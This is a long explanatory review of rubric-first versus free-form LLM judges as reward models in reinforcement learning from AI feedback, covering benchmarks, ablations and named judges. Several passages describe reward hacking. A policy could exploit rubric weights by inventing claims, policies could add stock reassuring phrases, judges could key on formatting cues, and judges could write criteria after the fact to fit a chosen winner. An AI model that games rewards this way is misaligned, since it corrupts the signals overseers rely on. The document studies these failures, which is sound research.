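# Structured rubrics versus free-form reasoning for reward models in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

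## What is the difference between a rubric-first judge and a free-form judge?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using grades from another model instead of a person. The model in training, called the policy, produces several responses to a prompt. The grading model, or judge, reads the responses and gives each one a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable, and the process repeats with a new prompt. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt.

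A rubric-first judge starts from a rubric, a set of explicit written criteria, and evaluates responses against it, while a free-form judge reasons in ordinary prose and then gives a verdict. Neither is needed when a script can easily check the answer, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running a program against its tests. But a script cannot tell whether a letter is kind or medical advice is useful. For such tasks the policy learns whatever the judge rewards, so it matters how the judge reaches its score. Which kind of judge gives more accurate and more stable rewards is still an open question.

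Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*. To train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, they wrote 16 principles in plain English, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The assistant produced two responses to each provocative prompt. The researchers gave a feedback model the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. They used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two letters as labels. They mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a separate scoring model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward.

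"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" contains early forms of both styles of judging. Its feedback model compares responses using a written criterion, called a principle, but each principle is vague and the model uses only one at a time. In a variant of the method, the researchers told the model to think step by step before it answered. This reasoning made the larger models clearly more accurate on a test of 438 comparisons, but it also made them overconfident, so they put nearly all their probability on the option they had argued for. Bai and colleagues clamped these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent because otherwise the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

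### Reward models that write and reward models that do not

A reward model is any model that turns a response, or a comparison of responses, into a reward. The older kind writes nothing. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe: take a language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y, and train it on pairs in which someone has marked the better response. The training fits a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

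P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. Researchers call a model trained this way a scalar reward model, and the scoring model at the end of the Constitutional AI pipeline is an example.

Scalar models are fast but opaque. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. One such model scored a correct sentence, saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false, but it still scored 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. The error barely affected the score and the extra length seems to have raised it, but nothing in the model's output shows this.

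Here, a judge is a reward model that can write text before its verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed direct comparisons on reasoning tasks and found that judges typically do better than scalar reward models built on the same base model, though they score more slowly. So if a rubric-first judge beats a scalar model, the gain may come from writing anything at all before the verdict, rather than from the rubric. The only fair baseline is a free-form judge with the same base model and training, and many studies do not include one.

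Judges can also be pointwise, scoring one response at a time, or pairwise, picking the better of two. Pointwise scores can serve as rewards directly, while pairwise choices must first be converted into a number for each response. The two methods often disagree. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers and had each model compare every pair 50 times and score every answer 50 times. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, yet both models still picked winners when asked to choose. A forced choice can produce a preference where the same judge's scores show hardly any, so if a study adds a rubric while also switching from pairwise to pointwise judging, either change could explain a difference in results.

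### The two definitions

Write x for the prompt, Y for the response or responses under judgement, t for the judge's reasoning and v for its verdict, which may be a score or a choice. A free-form judge J is then a single step:

(t, v) = J(x, Y)

The reasoning t can take any form, such as a list of criteria, a line-by-line reading of one response, or a defense of an initial general impression. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, attributes the weakness of this set-up to the judging prompt, which leaves the standard of evaluation implicit in the model.

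A rubric-first judge works in two steps. A rubric writer G produces the rubric R, and the judge then gives its verdict under that rubric:

R = G(x), or sometimes R = G(x, Y)

v = J(x, Y, R)

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) defines rubric-first judging in the form where the rubric writer receives only the prompt. In the other form, the writer also receives the responses. Much of the argument for and against rubrics depends on this difference.

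The word "rubric" comes from schools, where it means a scoring guide for teachers. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric's criteria to be explicit, clearly structured, separate from one another, and checkable by different evaluators with the same result. They also classify rubrics by level of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into statements that are each true or false of the response.

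For turning criteria into a score, *The Rules of the Game* treats a rubric as a list of k items, each with a description and a weight w. For item j the judge gives a mark cⱼ between 0 and 1, and the score of the response is the weighted average:

S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the same weighted sum but does not divide it by the total weight. Dividing keeps scores on the same scale across prompts, whether a rubric has three items or twenty. In implicit aggregation, a looser alternative, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall score. The judge then treats the weights as guidance, and nobody can see how much each criterion contributed.

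Many designs fall between the two pure types. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, a single model that reads the prompt and both responses. In one output, it writes criteria, names the better response (or a tie) under each, and gives a final preference. RM-R1, an earlier judge, also writes criteria before its verdict. Rubric-ARM, which *Beyond Rubrics* tests, uses one model for the rubric and another for the judgement. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents ReVeR, which derives hard rules and graded principles from the instruction alone, then judges each response separately with the help of software tools.

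People can also write the criteria. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Physicians wrote a separate weighted rubric for each conversation, and a language model marks each item pass or fail. Wolfe also counts Anthropic's constitution as a human-written rubric, one for safety that applies to all prompts.

*EnGRICH* (2026) uses a rubric to train a judge that writes free-form critiques without being given the rubric. A separate model reads the task and both responses and writes the rubric, which consists of one to five points that a good critique should address. During training, a verifier checks the judge's critique against these points.

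A judge that uses a rubric can still reason freely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) classifies judging formats by whether the judge marks each criterion true/false or from 0 to 10; whether it writes a critique before the mark, after it or not at all; and whether it handles one criterion per call or all of them together. These choices give twelve kinds of rubric judge. One that writes a paragraph of critique before every mark may do more free reasoning in total than a free-form judge.

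### One letter, judged both ways

Suppose the prompt is "summarise this letter in under 50 words for a ten-year-old", and the letter is from a school. It describes a broken boiler, thanks some builders, and announces that the school will be closed on Monday. A rubric writer might read the prompt and propose three yes-or-no criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2.

The policy produces two summaries for the child. The first is polished and 80 words long, and includes the wording "the premises will remain closed on Monday owing to essential remedial works". The second is 45 words long and uses plain language to describe the boiler and the nice builders, but leaves out the fact that the school is shut.

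| Criterion | Weight | Polished, 80 words | Plain, 45 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Words a ten-year-old knows | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the letter's main point | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted score | | 2/10 = 0.2 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

The plain summary wins easily. A free-form judge could well choose the polished one. It might reason that the polished summary is too long and stiff, but that a child who got only the plain one would turn up on Monday at a locked gate, and that a summary without the news barely counts as a summary. That argument is reasonable, but the same judge might also prefer the polished version simply because it reads well and then write the same argument to justify its choice, and an outside reader couldn't tell which had happened.

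The rubric's answer is easier to inspect, and inspecting it reveals a set of assumptions. The formula lets success on one criterion offset failure on another. Here the polished summary could win only if the main point had a weight above 8, more than the other two criteria together. The yes-or-no marks also treat 51 words as being as bad as 500. If length earned partial credit instead, and 80 words got a mark of 0.4, the polished summary's score would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and it would still lose. The weights also follow the wording of the prompt, which states the length and the reader but only implies "say what the letter says" through the verb "summarise". *Beyond Rubrics* found in its case analysis that rubrics written from the prompt alone can over-specify surface requirements in this way.

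A policy trained on this rubric would quickly learn to exploit it. Under these weights, a summary loses 0.2 for omitting the main point and 0.5 for exceeding the word limit. A third summary that included the main point in 45 simple words, along with an invented promise of free ice cream on Tuesday, would score a perfect 1.0 because no criterion penalizes invented claims.

### The case for each

The main argument for writing criteria first is that it limits after-the-fact justification. A judge that chooses between two responses and then explains its choice can produce reasons for either one.

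How much a rubric-first judge differs from a free-form judge depends on whether it really set its standard before choosing a winner. A judge like STEP-GRM writes its rubric before its verdict, but after reading both responses. If training then rewards only the final choice, the model can pick a winner by some superficial cue and write criteria to match. Chen and colleagues saw this happen in their own model. When they trained a version with reinforcement learning on the final preference alone, its agreement with human feedback on the final preference rose from 72.75 to 74.93 percent, but its share of correct verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.62 to 54.28 percent. The full STEP-GRM, whose training also supervised the criteria and the separate verdicts, reached 76.68 and 65.75 percent on the same measures. The exact criterion-level figures are somewhat uncertain, because another language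 model extracted the reference criteria from the human feedback and computed the scores. The decline is harder to dismiss, because agreement with an independent check on each criterion also dropped sharply during training when the researchers removed the criterion-level reward.

Liu and Wang respond to the same worry by hiding the responses from the rubric writer. This keeps the rubric independent of the responses, but *Beyond Rubrics* reports that rubrics written this way can miss what separates the candidates, or impose rigid criteria that do not fit what the policy wrote. The invented ice cream is an example. Free-form reasoning has an advantage here because a judge without a list can react to a flaw that nobody foresaw, and can decide that one failure is so serious that the rest no longer counts. Letting the rubric writer see the responses recovers some of that ability, but it also brings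 back some of the risk that the criteria will be written to suit a favourite.

Free-form judges used to have a reputation for rewarding length, and a rubric could counteract this with a criterion about content. That argument for rubrics is now weaker. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found almost no such bias, with a correlation between the difference in length and the verdict of about 0.01 or less for every judge. They used a single pairwise grading prompt, so other prompts could still bring the bias out. But anyone who defends rubrics as a way to correct length bias should first show that the judge in question favors longer responses.

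### What accuracy and stability mean

Accuracy is agreement with labels. For pairs it is preference accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that the label marks as better. Guessing gets 50 percent, which makes raw figures look better than they are, and the inflation grows or shrinks with the mix of labels. Statisticians correct for it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

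where pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ the agreement to expect by chance. The correction can be large. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues measured 84.9 percent raw agreement for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and a kappa of only 0.51. The kind of label matters as well. Some record what people preferred and others record which answer was correct, and a judge can be good at one and poor at the other. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness.

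A stable judge is consistent in several ways, the simplest being that it gives the same verdict when it judges the same pair again. Yagubyan measures this by the flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the judge's most common verdict on a pair. The average was 13.6 percent. More than a quarter of the pairs had a flip rate above 20 percent, and on one of them the most common verdict came up in only 44 percent of runs. These were small, older models, and Yagubyan deliberately picked closely matched answers, so ordinary pairs should give steadier results. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95 percent probability, and using 11 runs for every response would make the judging in a training run 11 times as expensive.

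Another part is consistency when the two responses swap places. Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the first-placed response's share of wins. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model of the size that many rubric studies train. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always chose the first response would repeat itself perfectly but be right only half the time.

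The last part is consistency over the course of training. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those used to test the judge, and it drifts toward whatever the judge overrates. Raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that after too much training, their policies added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to answers to most hostile prompts, a problem that no test on a fixed set of pairs could have revealed.

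A rubric-first judge has one more way to waver than a free-form judge, since the rubric itself may come out differently each time. For a score S under a random rubric R, the variance splits in two:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

The first term is how much the judge's assessments vary under a given rubric, and the second is how much they vary with the choice of rubric. A study that fixes one rubric and repeats only the judging measures only the first term. In training, a rubric written once per prompt at least holds all responses to that prompt to the same standard, even if generating the rubric again would have produced a different standard.

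Most comparisons of judges report accuracy on a handful of public benchmarks:

- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), each with one better and one worse response.
- RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, present as a harder successor, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, from factuality to precise instruction following. In five of them the judge must find the one good response among four, so guessing gets 25 percent; the sixth tests whether it treats equally valid answers alike. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original.
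- RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and writes each in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), so that a wrong answer can be the better-looking one.
- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 hard pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with labels for objective correctness. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so the score already includes some stability.
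- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). It has 18,593 prompts and joins a set of human preferences to a set with checkable answers, which draws on existing tests such as MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, as *S2J* (2025) lists them.

Strong general models have little room left to improve on some of these benchmarks. When JudgeBench appeared in 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. In the spring of 2026, Norman and colleagues measured 96.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though they showed each pair in only one order. Qwen 3 8B got 64.5 percent. A rubric can improve a judge of that size far more than one that is already nearly always right, and a gain on the small judge may not carry over to the large one.

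High accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee a good policy. The PPE paper compared benchmark scores with training results and found that, among the top reward models of 2024, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. In 2026, Liu and Wang reported a weaker result for rubric judges, where better preference accuracy did not necessarily lead to a better policy.

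## Do judges trained to write criteria first judge more accurately?

The evidence supports at most a slight gain in accuracy on some benchmarks. Four papers from 2025 report on language models trained to reason before judging, and each includes a comparison in which little changed except the form of the reasoning. Asking for written criteria, or for a fixed plan, raised accuracy by 2.4 points in one comparison, 0.6 in another and 0.2 in a third. In the fourth, requiring a list of criteria lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

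Like STEP-GRM and unlike Rubric-ARM, the judges in these papers are single models that write their reasoning and their verdict in one output.

### Training a judge to write its own rubric

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters to compare two responses. The main version of the prompt instructs the judge to first classify the user's request as chat or reasoning. Chat covers conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general help. Reasoning covers mathematics, code, and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference.

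For a chat request, the judge first reads both responses, then writes a rubric for that request, gives each criterion a percentage weight, and justifies its choices. It then compares the responses under the rubric, quoting or paraphrasing them, and names a winner. The weights only guide the judge, since no program adds up weighted marks.

For a reasoning request, the judge solves the problem itself instead of writing a rubric, then checks the two responses against its solution. Chen and colleagues reason that correctness matters most in such tasks, and that high-level criteria may help less than working out the answer.

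The first of two training stages is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written output. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgements for about 8,700 pairs of responses, but it picked the wrong response in roughly a quarter of them, mostly on the harder chat requests. For those pairs, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the request, the failed judgement and the correct answer, and had it write a corrected judgement. About a quarter of the example judgements were therefore written to justify an answer the writer had already been given.

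In the second stage, the judge practises on about 64,000 more pairs. It writes seven judgements of each pair, and GRPO reinforces the better ones using a very simple reward:

R = +1 if the judge picks the response that the label marks as better, and −1 otherwise

This reward does not depend on the rubric, which is riskier when the training data contains cues that reveal the right answer. Chen and colleagues planned to use a public dataset, but in one part of it, about 30 percent of the total, the rejected responses consistently contained a stray formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. A judge could have earned nearly full reward by looking for the marker, whatever rubric it wrote. They removed that part, but subtler cues of the same kind are harder to find.

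Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, builds on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It writes criteria (called "principles"), critiques the responses against them, and then scores each response from 1 to 10. It can score a single response or several side by side.

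Self-principled critique tuning trains the judge in two stages. First, an existing DeepSeek model judges each training example three times. The researchers discard judgements that contradict the label, along with examples that the model gets right every time, and fine-tune the new judge on the rest, mixed with about a million general instruction examples. They also collect some judgements with the correct answer in the prompt, and noticed that these sometimes cut the critique short, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. When there are several responses, the judge earns +1 if it gives the labelled best response the highest score and −1 otherwise.

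DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same responses many times. Each run shuffles the responses and produces new principles, a new critique and new scores. The final score of response i is the sum over k runs:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ,₁ + Sᵢ,₂ + … + Sᵢ,ₖ

Summing the scores from 32 runs turns a ten-point scale into one of up to 320 points, which separates responses that a single run would score as equal. An additional scalar model can rate the runs, so that only the half it rates highest count towards the sum. Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Average accuracy was 69.9 percent with a single run, 71.0 percent with 32 runs, and 72.8 percent when the scalar model filtered the 32 runs.

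### How much of the gain comes from the rubric

Chen and colleagues built up their method one step at a time on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and tested each version on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, free-form | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
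| With a rubric for every request | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With sorting into chat and reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone added 3.7 points, and the rubric added another 0.6. The rubric's gain amounts to about two more correct verdicts among the 358 pairs in the chat group and about five among the 456 in the hard chat group. Based on the group sizes, the standard error of such an average, meaning the typical error from testing on a limited number of pairs, is also roughly 0.6 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both versions judged the same pairs, but the table gives only one score per version and no spread over repeated training runs.

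This small gain may not come entirely from the rubric. The rubric prompt also includes instructions to support the analysis with quotations or summaries and to ignore the order of the responses. The free-form prompt includes neither instruction.

RewardBench is also poorly suited to detecting the effect. Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the full dataset to name the winner without reasoning, and it scored 90.9 on RewardBench, higher than the version with reinforcement learning and a rubric. Reasoning helped on other benchmarks. The answer-only judge scored 75.4 on RM-Bench, against 79.1 for RM-R1, and 65.9 on RMB, against 73.0. The step-by-step ablation covers only RewardBench, which hardly separates full reasoning from none, so it could easily miss a real benefit of rubrics.

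Results from the sorting step support dropping the rubric for reasoning tasks. Writing a rubric for every request left accuracy on reasoning pairs almost unchanged, at 94.2 percent instead of 94.4, while having the judge solve the problem raised it to 96.3. Knowing the correct answer also helped DeepSeek-GRM. When Liu and colleagues supplied it, the model's accuracy on the half of PPE with checkable answers rose from 59.8 to 91.6 percent.

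The last step, distillation, added another 0.6 points. The reward also changed at this step, since the earlier versions earned points for correct formatting as well as for correct verdicts. Chen and colleagues say distillation helps because weaker models often fail to discover good rubrics through reinforcement learning alone. Their example is a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A answers with a bare list of eleven symptoms, while Chatbot B explains seven and suggests seeing a healthcare provider.

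A 14-billion-parameter judge trained without distillation writes a rubric that weights relevance at 40 percent, comprehensiveness at 30, and clarity and organization at 30. These criteria would fit almost any question, and none covers whether the listed symptoms are correct. The judge picks Chatbot A, describing its list as comprehensive and well organized. RM-R1 weights accuracy at 40 percent, comprehensiveness at 30, clarity at 20 and helpfulness at 10. It criticizes some of the symptoms Chatbot A lists and picks Chatbot B, the correct choice according to the label.

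Both judges wrote a rubric, so the case compares a weak rubric with a strong one and doesn't test whether a rubric beats free-form reasoning. Even with the strong rubric, RM-R1 dismissed "vision loss" as untypical, although eye damage is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease. Swelling of the hands and feet, which only Chatbot A lists, is a common early sign. The verdict may still be right, because Chatbot B includes bodily pain, the most characteristic symptom, and Chatbot A leaves it out. But RM-R1 reached that verdict partly through a medical mistake, which it made while applying the criterion meant to make it careful.

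Experiments with DeepSeek-GRM give a larger estimate of how much criteria improve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed the principles, average accuracy fell from 69.9 to 67.5. It fell on all four benchmarks, by 4.0 points on RewardBench and by 1.6 to 1.9 on the others. A conventional pairwise judge that they trained with the same recipe, on all the data it could use, scored 67.8.

Untrained models benefited less reliably from writing their own principles. On the hard chat pairs of RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1 percent without principles and 75.9 with its own. Gemma 2 improved from 59.1 to 64.0 on the same pairs, but fell from 56.1 to 55.8 on pairs that test instruction following. Liu and colleagues then kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led to the right verdict. With these, GPT-4o reached 77.8 on hard chat and Gemma 2 reached 68.0. The filter used the answers to the test pairs,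 which a judge would not have in practice, so these figures show only how much good principles might help.

The more convincing evidence comes from giving GPT-4o principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.1 on hard chat, and from 56.0 to 58.3 on instruction following, though the principles had not been filtered using the correct answers. A different model could use the principles, so they must contain useful information. Some of that information may be a hint about the verdict, because DeepSeek-GRM reads the responses before it writes its principles. If it prefers the shorter of two responses, it can write a principle that requires brevity.

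Liu and colleagues also attribute the benefit of repeated judging to the principles, which they say let the judge assess the responses from a new angle in each run. Their ablation supports this only weakly. Going from one run to eight added 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 points without them.

### Judges that choose their own form of reasoning

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents judges, called RRMs, that reason at length without a set format. The researchers started with models already trained to write long chains of reasoning, then trained them with GRPO on about 420,000 labelled pairs, using the same reward of +1 or −1 and no examples of good judgements. The 32-billion-parameter RRM showed signs of checking its own work in 63 percent of outputs, compared with 53 percent for its base model. The prompt names some general criteria, including helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness,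 but they are the same for every request, and the judge does not have to write its own.

The control in this study is a judge with the same base model and data that gives its verdict without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 90.9 to 98.3 but lowered it on hard chat pairs from 85.1 to 81.1, and the overall average rose only from 90.4 to 91.2. Free reasoning seems to help most when the judge can work out a correct answer. One would expect a rubric to be more useful on hard chat, and RM-R1's rubric step did raise accuracy there by a point, though that was only about five pairs.

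The study has no rubric-first version of an RRM, so a comparison with RM-R1 has to use results from separate papers. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter RRM scored 91.2 and the RM-R1 model of the same size scored 91.4, but they started from different base models and the RRM had nearly six times as many training pairs. RM-R1 also has versions built on reasoning models, as RRMs are. The abridged prompt that Chen and colleagues print for these versions asks for an evaluation and a verdict and does not mention a rubric. At 32 billion parameters, the version built on a reasoning model averaged 81.5 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, against 81.2 for the version with explicit rubrics. It was 4.8 points better on RM-Bench, which has many mathematics and coding problems, and 3.2 points worse on RMB. The different starting models could explain these differences, but the pattern fits the idea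 that rubrics matter more for open-ended requests.

*Reward Reasoning Model* also tests its judges as a source of rewards. For each question, the policy wrote eight responses, and the judge compared each one with four randomly chosen others. The researchers used the Elo system from chess to turn the wins and losses into ratings, which served as rewards. A 7-billion-parameter policy steadily improved on two knowledge and reasoning tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, although the training questions came without answers. In a separate experiment, another policy trained on preference labels scored 55.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, when the labels came from the larger RRM and 51.9 when they came from GPT-4o. The confidence intervals overlap, and neither experiment includes a rubric-first judge.

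*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvalPlanner, which falls between free-form reasoning and a rubric. The judge writes a plan for evaluating responses to the request, carries out the plan, and gives a verdict. To create training examples, the researchers had a model write five plans for each request without seeing any responses. The model then carried out each plan eight times on a pair of responses, four times in each order. The researchers trained the judge to prefer attempts that ended in the right verdict over attempts that did not, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The finished judge receives the request and both responses together, so it can look at the responses before it plans, even though the plans in its training examples were written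 without them.

EvalPlanner's plans vary widely by task. For a programming task, it writes test cases, including some with invalid input. For a geometry problem, it calculates the missing angle and then lists accuracy, completeness and relevance as criteria. For a request for a discriminatory joke, it writes criteria about respect and empathy, a five-point scale, and an example of a good refusal. The plans often contain a rubric along with other material.

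Saha and colleagues tested whether leaving the judge's plans unconstrained affects its accuracy. The judge scored 86.8 percent on RewardBench with unconstrained plans, 84.8 with plans limited to a list of verification questions, and 83.9 with plans limited to a list of criteria. The score with criteria is no better than the untrained model's 84.0, and it is below the 86.2 of a judge trained to answer without reasoning.

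This ablation is the clearest evidence here against forcing a judge to write criteria, but its setting was unfavourable to rubrics. The judges trained on only 2,500 requests, all mathematics problems. A list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness does little to help a judge spot a wrong calculation, while an unconstrained plan can include a worked solution. The result agrees with RM-R1's finding that rubrics do not help on reasoning tasks. It is much weaker evidence about judges trained on ordinary conversations, for which Saha and colleagues did not compare the types of plan.

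Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, came closest to a controlled test in *J1*. They trained judges on 22,000 artificial pairs of responses, 17,000 to real chat requests and 5,000 to mathematics problems. To get a worse response to a chat request, they had a model answer a distorted version of it. For mathematics, they used solutions that reached the wrong answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO under two prompts. One asked the judge to think before giving its verdict, and the other required it to write a plan and then follow it.

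The two judges were almost equally accurate, averaging 61.5 percent with the thinking prompt and 61.7 percent with the planning prompt over six tests. The thinking prompt was ahead on RM-Bench and both halves of PPE, by at most 1.6 points. The planning prompt was ahead by 2.3 points on JudgeBench, 1.9 on FollowBenchEval and 0.1 on RewardBench. Its lead on FollowBenchEval amounts to only four of 205 pairs, though a plan ought to help with that test, where only one response in each pair satisfies every constraint in the request.

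J1, however, compares a loose request for criteria with a strict order to plan first, not criteria with no criteria. Whitehouse and colleagues describe their judges as learning to outline evaluation criteria and write reference answers, but this behavior may not have emerged from training alone. The thinking prompt already instructs the judge to include "your evaluation criteria for a high-quality response" in its reasoning and, when helpful, a reference answer. The experiment therefore suggests that enforcing the structure adds little once the judge is already thinking about criteria.

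### What is left when other things are equal

Each comparison below keeps the base model the same and changes the form of the reasoning. The last column gives the accuracy with criteria or a required plan minus the accuracy without them. For EvalPlanner, it subtracts the accuracy with a free plan instead.

| Judge | Source | Change | Tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Liu and colleagues | Principles or none | Average of four | +2.4 |
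| RM-R1 without distillation, 32B | Chen and colleagues | Rubric or free comparison | RewardBench | +0.6 |
| J1, 8B | Whitehouse and colleagues | Strict plan or loose request for criteria | Average of six | +0.2 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | Saha and colleagues | List of criteria or free plan | RewardBench | −2.9 |

The results differ partly because the papers use different baselines. DeepSeek-GRM's gain comes from comparing judging with principles to judging without them. J1 and EvalPlanner compare criteria with reasoning that can already contain criteria, so requiring them adds less. EvalPlanner's list of criteria also replaces worked solutions, which are more useful for the mathematics it trained on.

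None of the four comparisons controls for how much text the judge writes. A judge that writes a rubric usually writes more, and more reasoning can improve accuracy by itself. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, or pieces of words, and accuracy improved as the limit rose. A fair test would let the free-form judge use the same number of tokens, either for longer reasoning or for a second judgment. Extra computation can produce gains of this size. A majority vote over 16 runs raised the larger RRM from 91.2 to 91.9 on RewardBench, slightly more than the rubric added to RM-R1, though it took 16 times the computation.

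Other design choices had much larger effects than the rubric. EvalPlanner and the planning version of J1 use the same 8-billion-parameter base model, the same training pairs and a similar format, but EvalPlanner was trained with DPO and J1 with GRPO. On JudgeBench, where a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders, EvalPlanner scored 30.2 percent and J1 scored 44.3. Changing J1 from pairwise to pointwise judging raised its JudgeBench score from 42.0 to 57.7, mainly because the order of the responses cannot affect a judge that is given one at a time. The pointwise judge was less accurate by the ordinary measure, with 53.8 percent against 59.2 on the checkable half of PPE, where the pairwise judge was given each pair in only one order. If a study adds a rubric and makes either change at the same time, the change can therefore hide the rubric's effect.

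These judges may also have used their rubrics badly, because their reinforcement learning did not account for the quality of the criteria. STEP-GRM did better when its training also supervised the criteria, so rubrics might help more than the 2025 ablations suggest if judges learn to write them well and follow them.

The absolute scores from 2025 are out of date. J1's 70-billion-parameter judge picked the right response in 69 to 73 percent of JudgeBench pairs, depending on the order of the responses, while the best general models of 2026 were nearly always right. It is unclear whether a judge that strong would gain anything from writing criteria first. In the experiments with principles, GPT-4o was a stronger judge than Gemma 2. It gained nothing from principles it wrote itself, but about two points from principles written by the much smaller DeepSeek-GRM, which had been trained to write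 them.

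## When does adding a generated rubric make a judge worse?

A generated rubric most clearly makes a judge worse when the judge is small and writes the rubric from the prompt alone. The losses are largest on safety questions and most consistent on factual ones. Stronger judges usually lose less, and rubrics help most judges on prompts with precise instructions. Rubrics are more likely to help when they contain information the judge lacks, such as the correct answer or the standard used to assign the labels.

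Other experiments add a separate rubric to an existing judge's prompt instead of training a judge to write its own criteria. The same judge without the rubric can then serve as the baseline.

### The same judge with and without a rubric

*Beyond Rubrics* reports the most direct test. Judges picked the best response to each prompt in RewardBench and RewardBench 2 (excluding the latter's domain of tied answers), first without a rubric and then with criteria that a rubric writer had generated from the prompt.

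Qwen3-8B's score fell from 57.04 to 50.63 percent on RewardBench 2 and from 82.39 to 78.01 percent on RewardBench when it wrote its own rubrics. Rubric-ARM's judge scored 62.01 percent alone on RewardBench 2 and 60.79 percent with Rubric-ARM's rubric writer, even though its developers trained the two together. The score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger general model, barely changed, from 68.27 to 68.69 percent.

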